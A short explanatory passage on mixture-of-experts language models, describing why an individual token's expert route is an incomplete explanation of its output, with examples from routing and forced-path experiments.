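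In the four models that Li and colleagues studied, earlier MoE layers usually influenced routing more than attention did, except in the first few layers. Removing an expert can therefore change which experts run in later layers, and the effect of the removal can come from that change. The effect can also shrink if later experts compensate. In both cases, the original route doesn't show what would have happened without one of its experts.

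A token's route can also leave out part of the cause of an output, because it records only which experts processed that token, while attention brings in information from other tokens. In the clock-time experiment, Athmaram and colleagues forced the path for only the first four tokens that the model wrote, and digits still made up 60% of the output, compared with 79% when they forced every token. The later tokens followed the model's own routes, but they were mostly digits because the model could attend to the digits it had already written. An explanation of the tenth digit based only on its own route would miss the intervention that caused it.
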